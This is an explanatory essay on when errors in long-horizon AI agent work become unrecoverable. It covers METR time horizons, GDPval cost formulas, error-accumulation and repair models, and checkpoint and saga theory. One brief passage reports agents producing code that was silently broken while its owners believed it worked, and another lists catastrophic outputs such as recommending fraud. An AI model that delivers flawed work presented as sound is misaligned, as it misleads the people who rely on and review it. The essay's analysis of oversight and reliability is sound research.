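# When errors in long-horizon agent work stop being recoverable

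## The claim that mistakes in knowledge work are cheap

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop. It takes an action, such as opening a file or querying a database, then chooses the next one based on the result. An agent with access to a mail program can send a letter as well as draft it, whereas a chatbot needs a person to send it. Companies now give agents office and software work that runs for hours and occasionally for days, with little human checking. How much the limited checking matters depends on how much harm a mistake does. People often assume it does little, because somebody will catch the mistake and fix it.

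The harness is the software around the model that supplies context, runs the tool calls and keeps the state of the work between steps. A run is one attempt at a task from first step to last, and its full record is called a trajectory. Many steps in a run only read or calculate, but a state-changing action alters something outside the model, such as a file, a database or another person's inbox. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that reorders parts for a manufacturer. The agent collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order, and waits three weeks for the goods. The firm commits no money until the agent places the order. Nearly all of the run is spent waiting, and during that time the supplier may raise the price or stop answering.

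### How long agents work alone

The best-known measure of the tasks agents can manage comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a large set of tasks, records how long people take to do the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50% (Epoch AI, *METR Time Horizons*). METR updated its estimates in November 2026. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

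That week is how long the work would take a person, and the agent may need much less time. A 50% horizon means the model fails about half the tasks of that length. The failures are likely to be worse where nobody can check the result automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

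AI companies' own accounts are consistent with this. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI's agents were finishing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, though they failed 75% of the harder coding tasks involving the software that serves models to users.

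Some agent runs last for days. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents worked largely autonomously for eleven days on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but wrote no mathematics. The result contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines.

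Ordinary use looks quite different. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 interactive sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, where a turn is the agent's work following one human instruction. Turns averaged around ten actions and sometimes had more than a hundred. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, but only 20% of those on how to do it. In separate figures from early 2026, Anthropic reported a median turn of about 45 seconds and a 99.9th-percentile turn that grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. These numbers are already old for this field. The session study also excludes non-interactive use, where one would expect the long unattended runs.

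### Who makes the claim

The strongest form of the claim is roughly that a bad draft or a failing program hurts nobody until someone uses it. A person reviews it first and repairs it or throws it away, so the mistake takes up some reading time and perhaps requires a second attempt. A driver who misjudges a gap in traffic has no such chance to correct the mistake. On this view, agents can work in offices long before they are as reliable as a self-driving car has to be.

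Hardly anyone seems to make this claim so bluntly. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel mentions the comparison with driving as something "people will often say". They argue that self-driving took so long because the consequences of failure are so serious, which suggests that progress should be faster in work where they are less serious.

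The marketing writer Seth Godin makes a more careful version of the argument in *Trusting AI* (Seth's Blog, 2025). He thinks trusting an AI's output makes sense when you can backtrack from a mistake without much hassle or expense, or when you can inspect the work first. He means this as a restriction, and thinks it foolish to let an AI invest a whole retirement portfolio without oversight. The broader claim about knowledge work follows only if most of that work passes Godin's test.

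Human review was the expected practice. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) described people checking an AI's final work, and an OpenAI agent that handed control back to the user for passwords and payment details. Since then, the point at which people review work has moved. Joel Hellermark, founder of the AI company Sana, tells the software vendor Workday that people can approve "bodies of work" instead of each individual task. He compares this to sitting in a self-driving car, ready to correct it if it drifts. The analogy fits the older practice better than the one he recommends, because a person who approves a week of work at the end of the week isn't watching the work as it happens.

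Relying on a reviewer has a further problem: automation is supposed to remove the operator's need for the relevant expertise, but a human fail-safe works only if the operator still has it. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that tools which attempt full automation and fall short interfere with human expertise and sometimes undermine it. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, Gorman (2026) looked into cases where programmers said their agents had built complex software unattended. Where he was reasonably sure nobody had intervened, he found that the agents had not done the work reliably. Mutation testing, which plants small faults in a program to see whether its tests catch them, usually revealed a high probability that the code was broken without its owner realising it. Gorman is a declared sceptic and reports his own experience without a count of cases.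 Still, the claim that mistakes are cheap leaves out this kind of mistake, where the owner wrongly believes the program works.

### Karpathy's comparison with driving

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, rejected the contrast when Patel put it to him. He recalled a faultless demonstration ride in a Waymo car around 2014, and said that self-driving was still far from finished more than a decade later. He explained the delay as a "march of nines". The first nine is a system that works 90% of the time, the second is 99%, the third is 99.9%, and each nine takes about as much work as the one before. A product needs many nines before release if its failures have serious consequences.

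Karpathy accepted that mistakes don't have severe consequences in many jobs, or in much "vibe coding", in which people let a model write a program without studying the code. But he argued that they can in production software, where one slip can open a security hole and leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. In software, he said, "it's almost unbounded how terrible something could be". Patel added that if a human driver errs about once every seven years, a coding agent with the same error rate per unit of output would make its mistake much sooner, because it produces code constantly.

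Karpathy seems right about the stakes, although he argues from experience and gives no measurements. His example does not quite answer the strongest form of the claim, because a security hole does no harm until an attacker finds it. A reviewer could close it before then, a chance that a driver never gets. But nobody knows how long that chance will last, and once someone has copied the numbers, repairing the code will not bring them back. Later in the interview, Karpathy granted that digital things are far easier to change than physical ones, which makes the faulty code easier to fix but does not undo the leak.

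### The claim as a cost formula

OpenAI has put something very close to the claim into an equation. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, tested models on tasks from 44 occupations, which experienced professionals had built from their own work. For 220 of these tasks, other professionals compared a model's deliverable with a human expert's without being told which was which. To estimate what a model would save, Patwardhan and colleagues imagined a simple workflow: an expert tries the model, reviews the output, and does the task personally if the output is not good enough. The expected time is

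E[T₁] = M + R + (1 − w) · H

where M is the time the model takes, R the time the expert takes to review, H the time the expert would need to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate, meaning how often graders preferred its work. The same formula with prices in place of times gives the expected cost. On average H was 404 minutes, or $361 at median wages, and R was 109 minutes, or $86. If the expert is willing to try the model up to n times before taking over, the formula becomes

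E[Tₙ] = (M + R) · (1 − (1 − w)ⁿ) / w + (1 − w)ⁿ · H

Dividing H by these times gives the speed-up over an unaided expert. A figure below 1 means that the model slows the expert down.

| Model | Win rate | No review | One try, then redo | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
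| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

These models are now well behind the frontier, and win rates will have changed, but the structure of the formula is the same. Even a model that never failed would make the expert less than four times as fast, because the 109 minutes of review would remain. Leaving out review raised GPT-5's calculated speedup to ninety times. As models improve, review takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so the temptation to skip it grows, even though the claim depends on it.

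The formula assumes that a bad deliverable costs only one review and one redo. That is reasonable only if reviewers catch every bad deliverable before anyone acts on it. By the formula, trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task. If reviewers miss one bad deliverable in ten, that saving is gone once the average miss costs more than about $1,250. This rough estimate somewhat overstates the danger, since many of the deliverables that lost to the human expert were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which they say can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

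A further group of experts graded how bad GPT-5's failures were. Their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of failures were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis, a recommendation to commit fraud or an insult to a customer. GPT-5 lost at most about 61% of comparisons, so catastrophic failures made up under 2% of all its deliverables.

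Whether 2% is small depends on what happens to the deliverables. Those counted as catastrophic would have been catastrophic *if used*, but nobody used them. GDPval tasks are one-shot, end in a file for someone to read, and exclude work that involves communication between people. The claim is most plausible for tasks like these. But an agent that sends an email or changes a customer's record during its run has already used its own output by the time a reviewer sees it.

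### Four conditions for a cheap mistake

A mistake is cheap, then, only if all of the following hold:

1. Someone or something notices it.
2. This happens within the recovery window, the period after the mistake during which it is still possible to restore the earlier state at acceptable cost.
3. Someone can undo its effects or make them good.
4. The repair costs little.

Suppose an agent spends a week on the books of an American firm with European suppliers. On Monday it looks up the exchange rate, finds 1.18 dollars to the euro, and enters 1.08. This is the first mistake, meaning the earliest step in the run that is wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. If the source itself had shown 1.08, the books would be just as wrong, but the agent would not have made a mistake in this sense. The mistake is also a silent error, because it produces no error message, failed check or other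 visible sign when it occurs. An invoice for €10,000 now enters the ledger as $10,800 instead of $11,800, and every other euro invoice is also about 8.5% too low. On Wednesday the agent emails the owner a profit figure, which is too high because the costs are too low. On Thursday it pays the suppliers, and on Friday it files a tax return.

The detection delay is the time, or the number of steps, between a mistake and when someone or something notices it. If the owner spots the wrong rate on Tuesday, the delay is one day and the repair requires only correcting one number and recalculating. This is a recoverable error, meaning that somebody notices it within its recovery window and somebody can then undo its effects or make them good.

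By Friday evening the same wrong number has several effects, each with its own window. The ledger is still easy to correct. The suppliers were underpaid, and the firm can send them the difference, which is compensation, a later action that makes up for an effect without restoring the earlier state. The firm can amend the tax return, though this takes some paperwork and may bring a penalty. But suppose the owner read the routine email the agent sent on Wednesday and, relying on the profit figure, signed a long lease that night. Signing the lease was an irreversible action, one whose effects are impossible or prohibitively expensive to undo.

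Checkpoints help with part of this. A harness can save a copy of the state, called a checkpoint, on Monday morning and return to it later, which is called a rollback. A rollback on Friday would restore the ledger, but it would also discard four days of mostly sound work, and it would not retrieve the payments or cancel the lease.

The Fermat run's setup almost guaranteed that it met the conditions. Lean rejected a faulty proof at once, a rejected proof changed nothing outside the project, and another attempt took only computing time. Lean cannot check whether a statement is the one the agents should be proving, but other agents usually checked each statement before work on it began, and they caught several false ones early. Few offices have comparable checks, so it is often up to a person to notice a mistake. Experiments in which people approve an agent's dangerous commands test how well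 that works. How often the third condition fails depends in part on what share of agents' actions is irreversible, which usage records can help to estimate. A mistake is cheap only if every condition holds, so if each held nine times in ten, given that the ones before it held, a mistake would be cheap only about two times in three.

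## Mathematical models of how mistakes accumulate and get repaired

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ. At 99% per step, this gives about 37% over 100 steps and about 0.004% over 1,000. People usually cite the calculation as a reason for pessimism about long runs, but it also works the other way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearranged it to find the number of steps H that a model can complete with success rate s:

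H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the target success rate s is 50%, an agent that is 99% reliable per step can run for 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable can run for 693. The gain of less than one percentage point would barely show up in a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible run ten times as long.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and equally harmful, and that none are repaired. Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns. They then varied the number of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, and models made more errors at turn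 100 when that record contained more errors. Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for current agents than for the models of 2025.

The formula can also be too pessimistic when errors depend on each other. If half of all runs contain no errors and the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average rate is still 1%, but about 57% of 100-step runs are flawless instead of 37%, because more of the errors fall in runs that have already failed. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) argues that agents' errors do cluster, since a confused agent tends to stay confused. The paper also reports that the effect of task length depends on the kind of work. Ten open models were run on 396 tasks, and each run was scored by the weighted share of subtasks it completed. Between tasks of under five minutes and tasks of over two hours, the score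 fell from 0.90 to 0.44 for software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing.

It is also unclear what n should count. Some critics apply the formula to each token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's output. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) object in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that only about 5% to 10% of tokens depend on distant context, while the rest become more predictable as the text goes on. They argue that the number of consequential choices therefore grows much more slowly than the text, and sometimes stops growing.

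### Ord's half-life and its later tests

Toby Ord, in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), replaced steps with minutes. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where a minute means a minute of the time a person would need. In survival analysis, the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives the same curve as radioactive decay:

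S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, and T₅₀ is METR's 50% time horizon, which serves as the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model predicts that the 80% horizon should be about 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model in the data, METR had estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged, without a formal test, that it fitted roughly as well as METR's own, with one free parameter instead of two.

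Human success rates did not fit the constant-hazard curve. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 6% on twelve-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting earlier mistakes, and he took the agents' curve as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at it.

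That inference is weak because METR scores the finished task, so a run where the agent makes a mistake and fixes it counts as a success. The hazard rate therefore reflects only the mistakes the agent didn't repair. An agent that makes many mistakes but repairs most of them could have the same half-life as one that makes few and repairs none.

A rival explanation is that long tasks are simply harder. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task as an opponent and its length as the opponent's strength, much as chess ratings predict who will win a game. In the simplest version, the chance of success on a task of length t is T₅₀ / (T₅₀ + t), where T₅₀ is the 50% horizon. This puts the 80% horizon at exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is slightly closer to the Claude figure than Ord's third is. This version doesn't require a task to be a chain of subtasks, so it doesn't describe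 recovery.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter k:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

In a Weibull model, the hazard is constant if the shape parameter k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* estimates k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For a given half-life, a falling hazard means more success on long tasks but shorter tasks at high reliability. An agent with a one-hour half-life would have about a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task, compared with 6% under a constant hazard, but the task it can do 99% of the time would shrink from about 52 seconds to about 3. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times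 longer. Ord concludes that these horizons are deeply uncertain.

The falling hazard may itself be an artifact of averaging over different tasks. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of two hours, with a constant hazard in each. The average success rate is 28% on two-hour tasks and about 13% on four-hour tasks. If the hazard were constant across all tasks, the four-hour rate would be 28% squared, or about 8%, so the hazard appears to fall in the averages even though it is constant within every task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved the general result that no curve of METR's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

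Repeated runs of the same task provide more information. If the hazard is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed should equal the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. In METR's records, double successes were more common than this predicts for all five frontier models in the older data release and nine of ten in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. But none of the ten newer models showed this pattern when Zhao kept only tasks that METR had timed people doing and dropped those with estimated times.

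This approach assumes that the first part of a long task is as hard as the same work set as a short task, and Zhao also tested that assumption. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through chains of arithmetic in which each result fed the next. When the chain had 24 steps, 697 of 800 runs got all of them right. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, 573 of 800 runs got those 24 right. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second open model showed a larger drop. The tests used arithmetic rather than agent work, but they show how an agent could do worse on longer tasks even if its mistakes didn't accumulate.

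The half-life is still a useful rule of thumb for the middle of the range, but we can't infer from it how well agents recover, which is what Ord hoped to learn.

### Where the square comes from

All of these models end when a failure occurs. Research on imitation learning, in which a program learns a task by copying an expert, covers the harm a mistake causes afterward.

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of an expert driver. It then drives for T steps, called the horizon, and receives a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. In the situations the expert encounters, it picks the wrong action with probability ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the program's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, and that on some problems the excess does grow as fast as T².

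The reason is that the good driver never drifts to the edge of the road, so the recordings never show how to steer back. Once the program drifts, it is in a state it knows nothing about, and in the worst case it gets every remaining step wrong. A mistake at the first step then costs T, a mistake at the second costs T − 1, and so on. If ε is small, the expected cost is about

ε·T + ε·(T − 1) + … + ε·1 = ε·T(T + 1)/2

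One factor of T counts the steps at which a mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps that a mistake goes on to affect. With ε at one in ten thousand, a run of 100 steps loses about half a step on average. A run of 1,000 steps, ten times as long, loses about 48, nearly a hundred times as much.

The second factor disappears if the program can get back on course. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proves that the excess cost is then at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs only a few steps to recover, u is a small constant and the excess cost grows at most in proportion to the length of the run. If u is 5, the 1,000-step run above loses at most half a step.

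For the linear bound, ε has to be the error rate in the states that the program itself reaches. Ross and colleagues therefore developed DAgger, a method in which they let the program drive, asked the expert what it should have done in each state it reached, added the answers to the training data and retrained the program. The linear bound thus requires both an environment that allows recovery and a learner that has practised recovering.

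*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) calls the first of these requirements the recoverability constant, H. It is roughly the number of steps the expert needs to recover from an arbitrary mistake. In a toy problem called LOOP, a learner can enter a state that the expert never demonstrated and keep making errors there, but a single right action would bring it back, so H is 1. In another, called CLIFF, one wrong action puts the learner in a state it can never leave, so H is as large as T. The bound is εHT, which is linear in T for LOOP and quadratic for CLIFF.

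When a mistake can't be undone, as on a cliff, even having an expert answer the learner's questions throughout training does not solve the problem. Swamy and colleagues proved that the learner may then need an error rate proportional to 1/T, where T is the length of a run, to keep its total loss growing only linearly with T. If runs become ten times longer, it has to make mistakes a tenth as often.

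*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth of error with the horizon without further assumptions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that plain copying with a suitable training objective gives linear growth if the expert always acts the same way in the same state and the learner uses one policy throughout instead of a separate one for each step. The method limits how many runs contain any mistake, but a mistake can still do as much damage as before. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) showed that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon when actions are continuous quantities, such as steering angles.

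These are mostly worst-case bounds, and today's agents learn from much more than copying, so T² does not predict how errors accumulate in office work. The distinction between LOOP, where a mistake can be repaired, and CLIFF, where it can't, is more useful. In the bookkeeping example, the wrong exchange rate is a loop as long as somebody can correct the ledger, but the lease the owner signed because of it is a cliff. Imitation theory does not model a mistake that starts as a loop and becomes a cliff without anyone noticing.

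### A model with repair

A small model can add this. Its numbers are an illustration, not measurements. At each step of a run:

- the agent makes a new mistake with probability e
- someone or something repairs each open mistake with probability r
- each open mistake becomes permanent with probability c.

An open mistake therefore stays open for 1/(r + c) steps on average. Each of those steps carries a chance c of making it permanent, so the share of mistakes that eventually become permanent is c/(r + c). Over n steps, the expected number of permanent errors is

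n · e · c/(r + c)

and if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is about 1 minus e^(−m), where m is that expected number and the e in this expression is the mathematical constant 2.718.

A run of 1,000 steps with a 1% chance of a mistake at each step has ten mistakes on average. In this example, c is 0.008.

| Repair rate r | Average steps open | Share made permanent | Permanent errors | Chance of at least one |
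|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 4% | 0.4 | 32% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 14% | 1.4 | 75% |
| 0.01 | 56 | 44% | 4.4 | 99% |
| 0 | 125 | 100% | 10 | over 99.9% |

The agent is equally careless in every row. By the pⁿ formula it would almost never complete such a run without a mistake. With a repair rate of 0.2, though, about 68% of its runs leave no permanent error, while at 0.01 only about 1% do. (The counts include mistakes that are still open when the run ends and become permanent later. At the 0.01 rate there are about 0.25 mistakes of this kind per run.)

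The best remedy also depends on the row. Making half as many mistakes always halves the number of permanent errors. Doubling the repair rate does almost as well when repair is fast, cutting permanent errors from 0.4 to about 0.2, but when repair is slow it only cuts them from 4.4 to about 2.9. Halving c has the same effect as doubling r, because only the ratio between them matters. In this model, an agent that halves c by waiting for a check before sending the email gains as much as one that checks twice as often.

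### The rates that nobody has measured

The value of c comes from Anthropic's usage figures, in which about 0.8% of agents' actions appeared irreversible. Using it here assumes that every irreversible action makes every mistake open at the time permanent. Most of them probably don't. If an agent has used a wrong exchange rate, for example, emailing someone the profit figure might make that mistake permanent, but emailing them about a meeting would not. If only one irreversible action in ten depended on any given open mistake, c would be 0.0008. The slow-repair run would then leave about 0.7 permanent errors instead of 4.4, and the chance of at least one would fall from 99% to about 52%.

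For this reason 0.008 is probably an upper bound, but this isn't guaranteed. Some mistakes become irreversible without any further action by the agent, because a filing deadline passes, a backup expires, or the owner signs a lease. Sometimes the mistake is itself the irreversible action, as when an agent pays the wrong supplier. Such a mistake is never in the open state, so the repair rate doesn't affect it.

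Nobody seems to have measured r for agents doing ordinary office work, or c as the model defines it (the chance per step that a particular open mistake becomes permanent). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs and found that no response ever removed the faulty state, which hints that mistakes persist. But we can't estimate r from failed runs alone, because they leave out the runs in which the agent repaired its mistakes and succeeded.

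The repair model is a small absorbing Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where some states are impossible to leave. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits larger chains to records of agent runs and calculates the chance that an agent reaches a correct answer within a given number of steps. Researchers could fit the repair model in the same way, with "open", "repaired" and "permanent" as the states. They would first have to find the silent errors and then follow them after the run ended, because that is when a customer or a tax office may act on them.

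*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes how errors left in a model's context might cause more errors. If each earlier error adds to the chance of a new one, the error rate at step t is roughly q(1 + a)^(t−1), where q is the error rate with a clean context and a is the strength of the effect. If a were 0.01, the error rate would double about every 70 steps. But the paper does not estimate q or a from data, and it offers the formula only as a qualitative approximation.

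Even a correct average for r could mislead. Suppose 90% of mistakes are easy to notice and have a repair rate of 0.2, while the other 10% are silent and never repaired. The average repair rate is 0.18, for which the formula gives about 0.4 permanent errors per run. The true number is about 1.3, because silent mistakes always become permanent eventually. The model also doesn't account for severity. It counts a misspelt name in a sent email and a payment to a fraudster as one permanent error each.

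These models cannot show whether mistakes in knowledge work do little harm, because their results depend on the repair rate the modeler assumes. Someone who believes reviewers catch mistakes quickly will choose a rate near 0.2 and find that most long runs end well, but almost none do at 0.01, the rate a skeptic will choose.

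## What computer science says about undoing actions

Computer scientists have studied how to undo actions since at least the 1970s, mainly for databases and for supercomputer programs that run for days. They were thinking of crashes and cancelled bookings, but much of the theory also applies to agents.

### Checkpoints and the outside world

A program that crashes can roll back to its latest checkpoint. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) covers a harder case, in which several programs exchange messages. Suppose program A sends a message to program B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it saved before sending. B now has a message that A has no record of sending. To make the two agree, B must roll back as well, and so must any program that B has since sent messages to. In the worst case, called the domino effect,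 every program returns to its starting state. Programs can prevent this by coordinating their checkpoints.

A printer can't take back a printed character, and a cash machine can't retrieve the money it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues call everything of this kind the "outside world" and model it as a process that never rolls back. This creates the output commit problem. Before the system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it sends the message, whatever fails later. A cash machine, for example, has to store the withdrawal safely before it pays. Otherwise a crash could bring back a state in which the customer has the cash but the account still shows the old balance. This safeguard delays each output.

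The same problem arises when an agent sends email. If the agent's harness crashes just after sending an invoice and restarts from an older checkpoint, the agent may send the invoice again.

Output commit keeps the system's records consistent with what it sent, but it doesn't make the message correct. Elnozahy and colleagues assume that a failing program stops, and they exclude programs that keep running and produce wrong results. An agent that emails the owner a wrong profit figure can still meet the output commit condition. To be sure the figure was right, the agent would have to check all the work behind it before sending the email.

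### Sagas and compensation

Databases protect their contents with transactions, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. The database usually locks the records that a transaction uses until it finishes, so nobody else can act on half-finished work. This works well when a transaction lasts a fraction of a second. But if an agent kept a transaction open for two days while it waited for a manager to approve a price, it would block everyone else who needed those records.

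Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such long transactions into a series of short ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect and releases its locks immediately. The programmer supplies a compensating transaction Cᵢ for each step that may need undoing. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Either the whole saga runs, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order.

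Their example is a program that books seats on several flights. If it has booked three of five seats and can't continue, it cancels the three. Cancelling does not restore the earlier state. Suppose a flight had 40 bookings, the program made it 41, and three other customers then brought it to 44. The cancellation has to subtract one, which leaves 43. If it wrote back the old value of 40, it would erase the other three customers' bookings.

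The cancellation can also fail. It may contain a bug or try to read a file that does not exist, and running it again will probably produce the same error. Garcia-Molina and Salem describe the saga as stuck at this point, because the system can neither finish it nor abort it. In the flight example, the customer is left with three seats for a journey that needs five. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem suggested writing a second version of the cancellation that works differently, or calling in a programmer, which they admitted was inelegant but practical. The last resort therefore depended on a person noticing the problem and having time to fix it.

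Modern systems also have trouble undoing actions. arc42's *saga pattern*, a guide for software architects, describes a system that refunds a charge because it seems to have timed out, and then the charge goes through. The guide also warns against putting an irreversible action, such as a payout or an email, before steps that can still fail.

Some steps have no compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of a transaction that fires a missile. They are more hopeful about sending a letter, since a second letter can explain the first, and about issuing a cheque, since the bank can stop it. They also describe avoiding compensation by retrying the remaining steps until the saga finishes. That helps after a crash, but it makes things worse if the agent is booking the wrong trip.

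### Errors that get into the backups

Rollback works only if the checkpoint doesn't contain the error. After a crash it usually doesn't, because the program stopped at once, but after a silent error the program keeps running and every later checkpoint contains the error. To recover by rollback, someone therefore has to detect the error before the last clean checkpoint is deleted.

Suppose a firm backs up its ledger every night and keeps each backup for 14 days. On day 1 an agent enters a wrong exchange rate, so the last clean backup is from the night before. If the owner finds the error on day 5, the firm still has ten clean backups. On day 14 it has only one, which it deletes that night. On day 20 all fourteen of its backups, from nights 6 to 19, contain the wrong rate.

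The firm can still correct the ledger from its invoices. If the agent had instead deleted the only copy of a contract on day 1, the firm could have recovered it only until the night of day 14.

More frequent backups would not help if the firm still kept only 14, because hourly backups would reach back just 14 hours. Seven daily and seven weekly backups would take the same space and reach back about seven weeks, but a rollback could lose up to a week more work.

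Benoit, Herault and colleagues (2025), in *Partial Detectors Versus Replication To Cope With Silent Errors*, point out that storing many checkpoints is not enough without some way to tell which are valid. Finding a valid copy is easier for a ledger than for a physics simulation, because once the owner knows that the rate is wrong, a few look-ups in older backups will show when it changed.

### How often to save

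Saving too often wastes time on checkpoints, and saving too rarely wastes work after a crash. Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on checkpointing strategies*, derive the standard compromise, the Young-Daly formula. Let C be the time a checkpoint takes, μ the average time between failures, and W the amount of work between checkpoints. Checkpoints take up about C/W of the running time. A crash comes on average halfway through an interval and costs W/2 of work, which adds a share of W/(2μ). The sum is smallest when the two shares are equal:

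W = √(2μC)

If a program crashes every 15 hours on average and each checkpoint takes 2 minutes, the program should save a checkpoint every 60 minutes. It then spends about 3.3% of its time saving checkpoints and another 3.3% redoing work lost in crashes.

*On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) showed that slow detection doesn't change the best interval between checkpoints if the system keeps every checkpoint and can tell which ones are clean. The detection delay then adds the same amount of lost time to each error, however often the program saves.

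With limited storage, however, following the formula can be dangerous. Aupy and colleagues considered a supercomputer that keeps its last three checkpoints during a ten-day job. Errors occur every 8.8 hours on average and take about 18 minutes to detect. When a checkpoint takes ten minutes, the best interval is about 100 minutes, and the chance of losing every clean copy during the job is about 1 in 2,600. When a checkpoint takes only one minute, the best interval falls to about half an hour and the chance rises to one in two, because the machine saves more often and its three checkpoints cover less time. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 requires saving about every 110 minutes, which raises the wasted time from under 10% to 15%.

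An agent harness that saves the state after every action but keeps only the last fifty copies can roll back an error only if somebody notices it within fifty actions.

Aupy and colleagues' remedy is to verify the state before saving it, so that the newest checkpoint is always clean. Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors*, extended this to systems that suffer both crashes and silent errors. For silent errors alone, a verification that takes time V adds to the cost of each checkpoint. An error also costs the whole interval instead of half, because the program keeps working until the next verification. The share of time lost is roughly (C + V)/W + W/μ, which is smallest at

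W = √(μ(C + V))

If verification takes 2 minutes in the example above, the best interval is still 60 minutes, but the total loss doubles to about 13%. If it takes 14 minutes, the best interval is two hours and the loss is about 27%. Thorough checks add substantial overhead even in this favourable case, where they catch every error.

Most real checks miss some errors. Benoit, Herault and colleagues study checks that may miss an error at first but always catch it within D steps, because the error grows. Their simplest scheme runs a check every D − 1 steps and keeps two checkpoints. A passed check proves that the previous checkpoint was clean, though the current state may still contain an error. If a check fails, the program returns to the older checkpoint.

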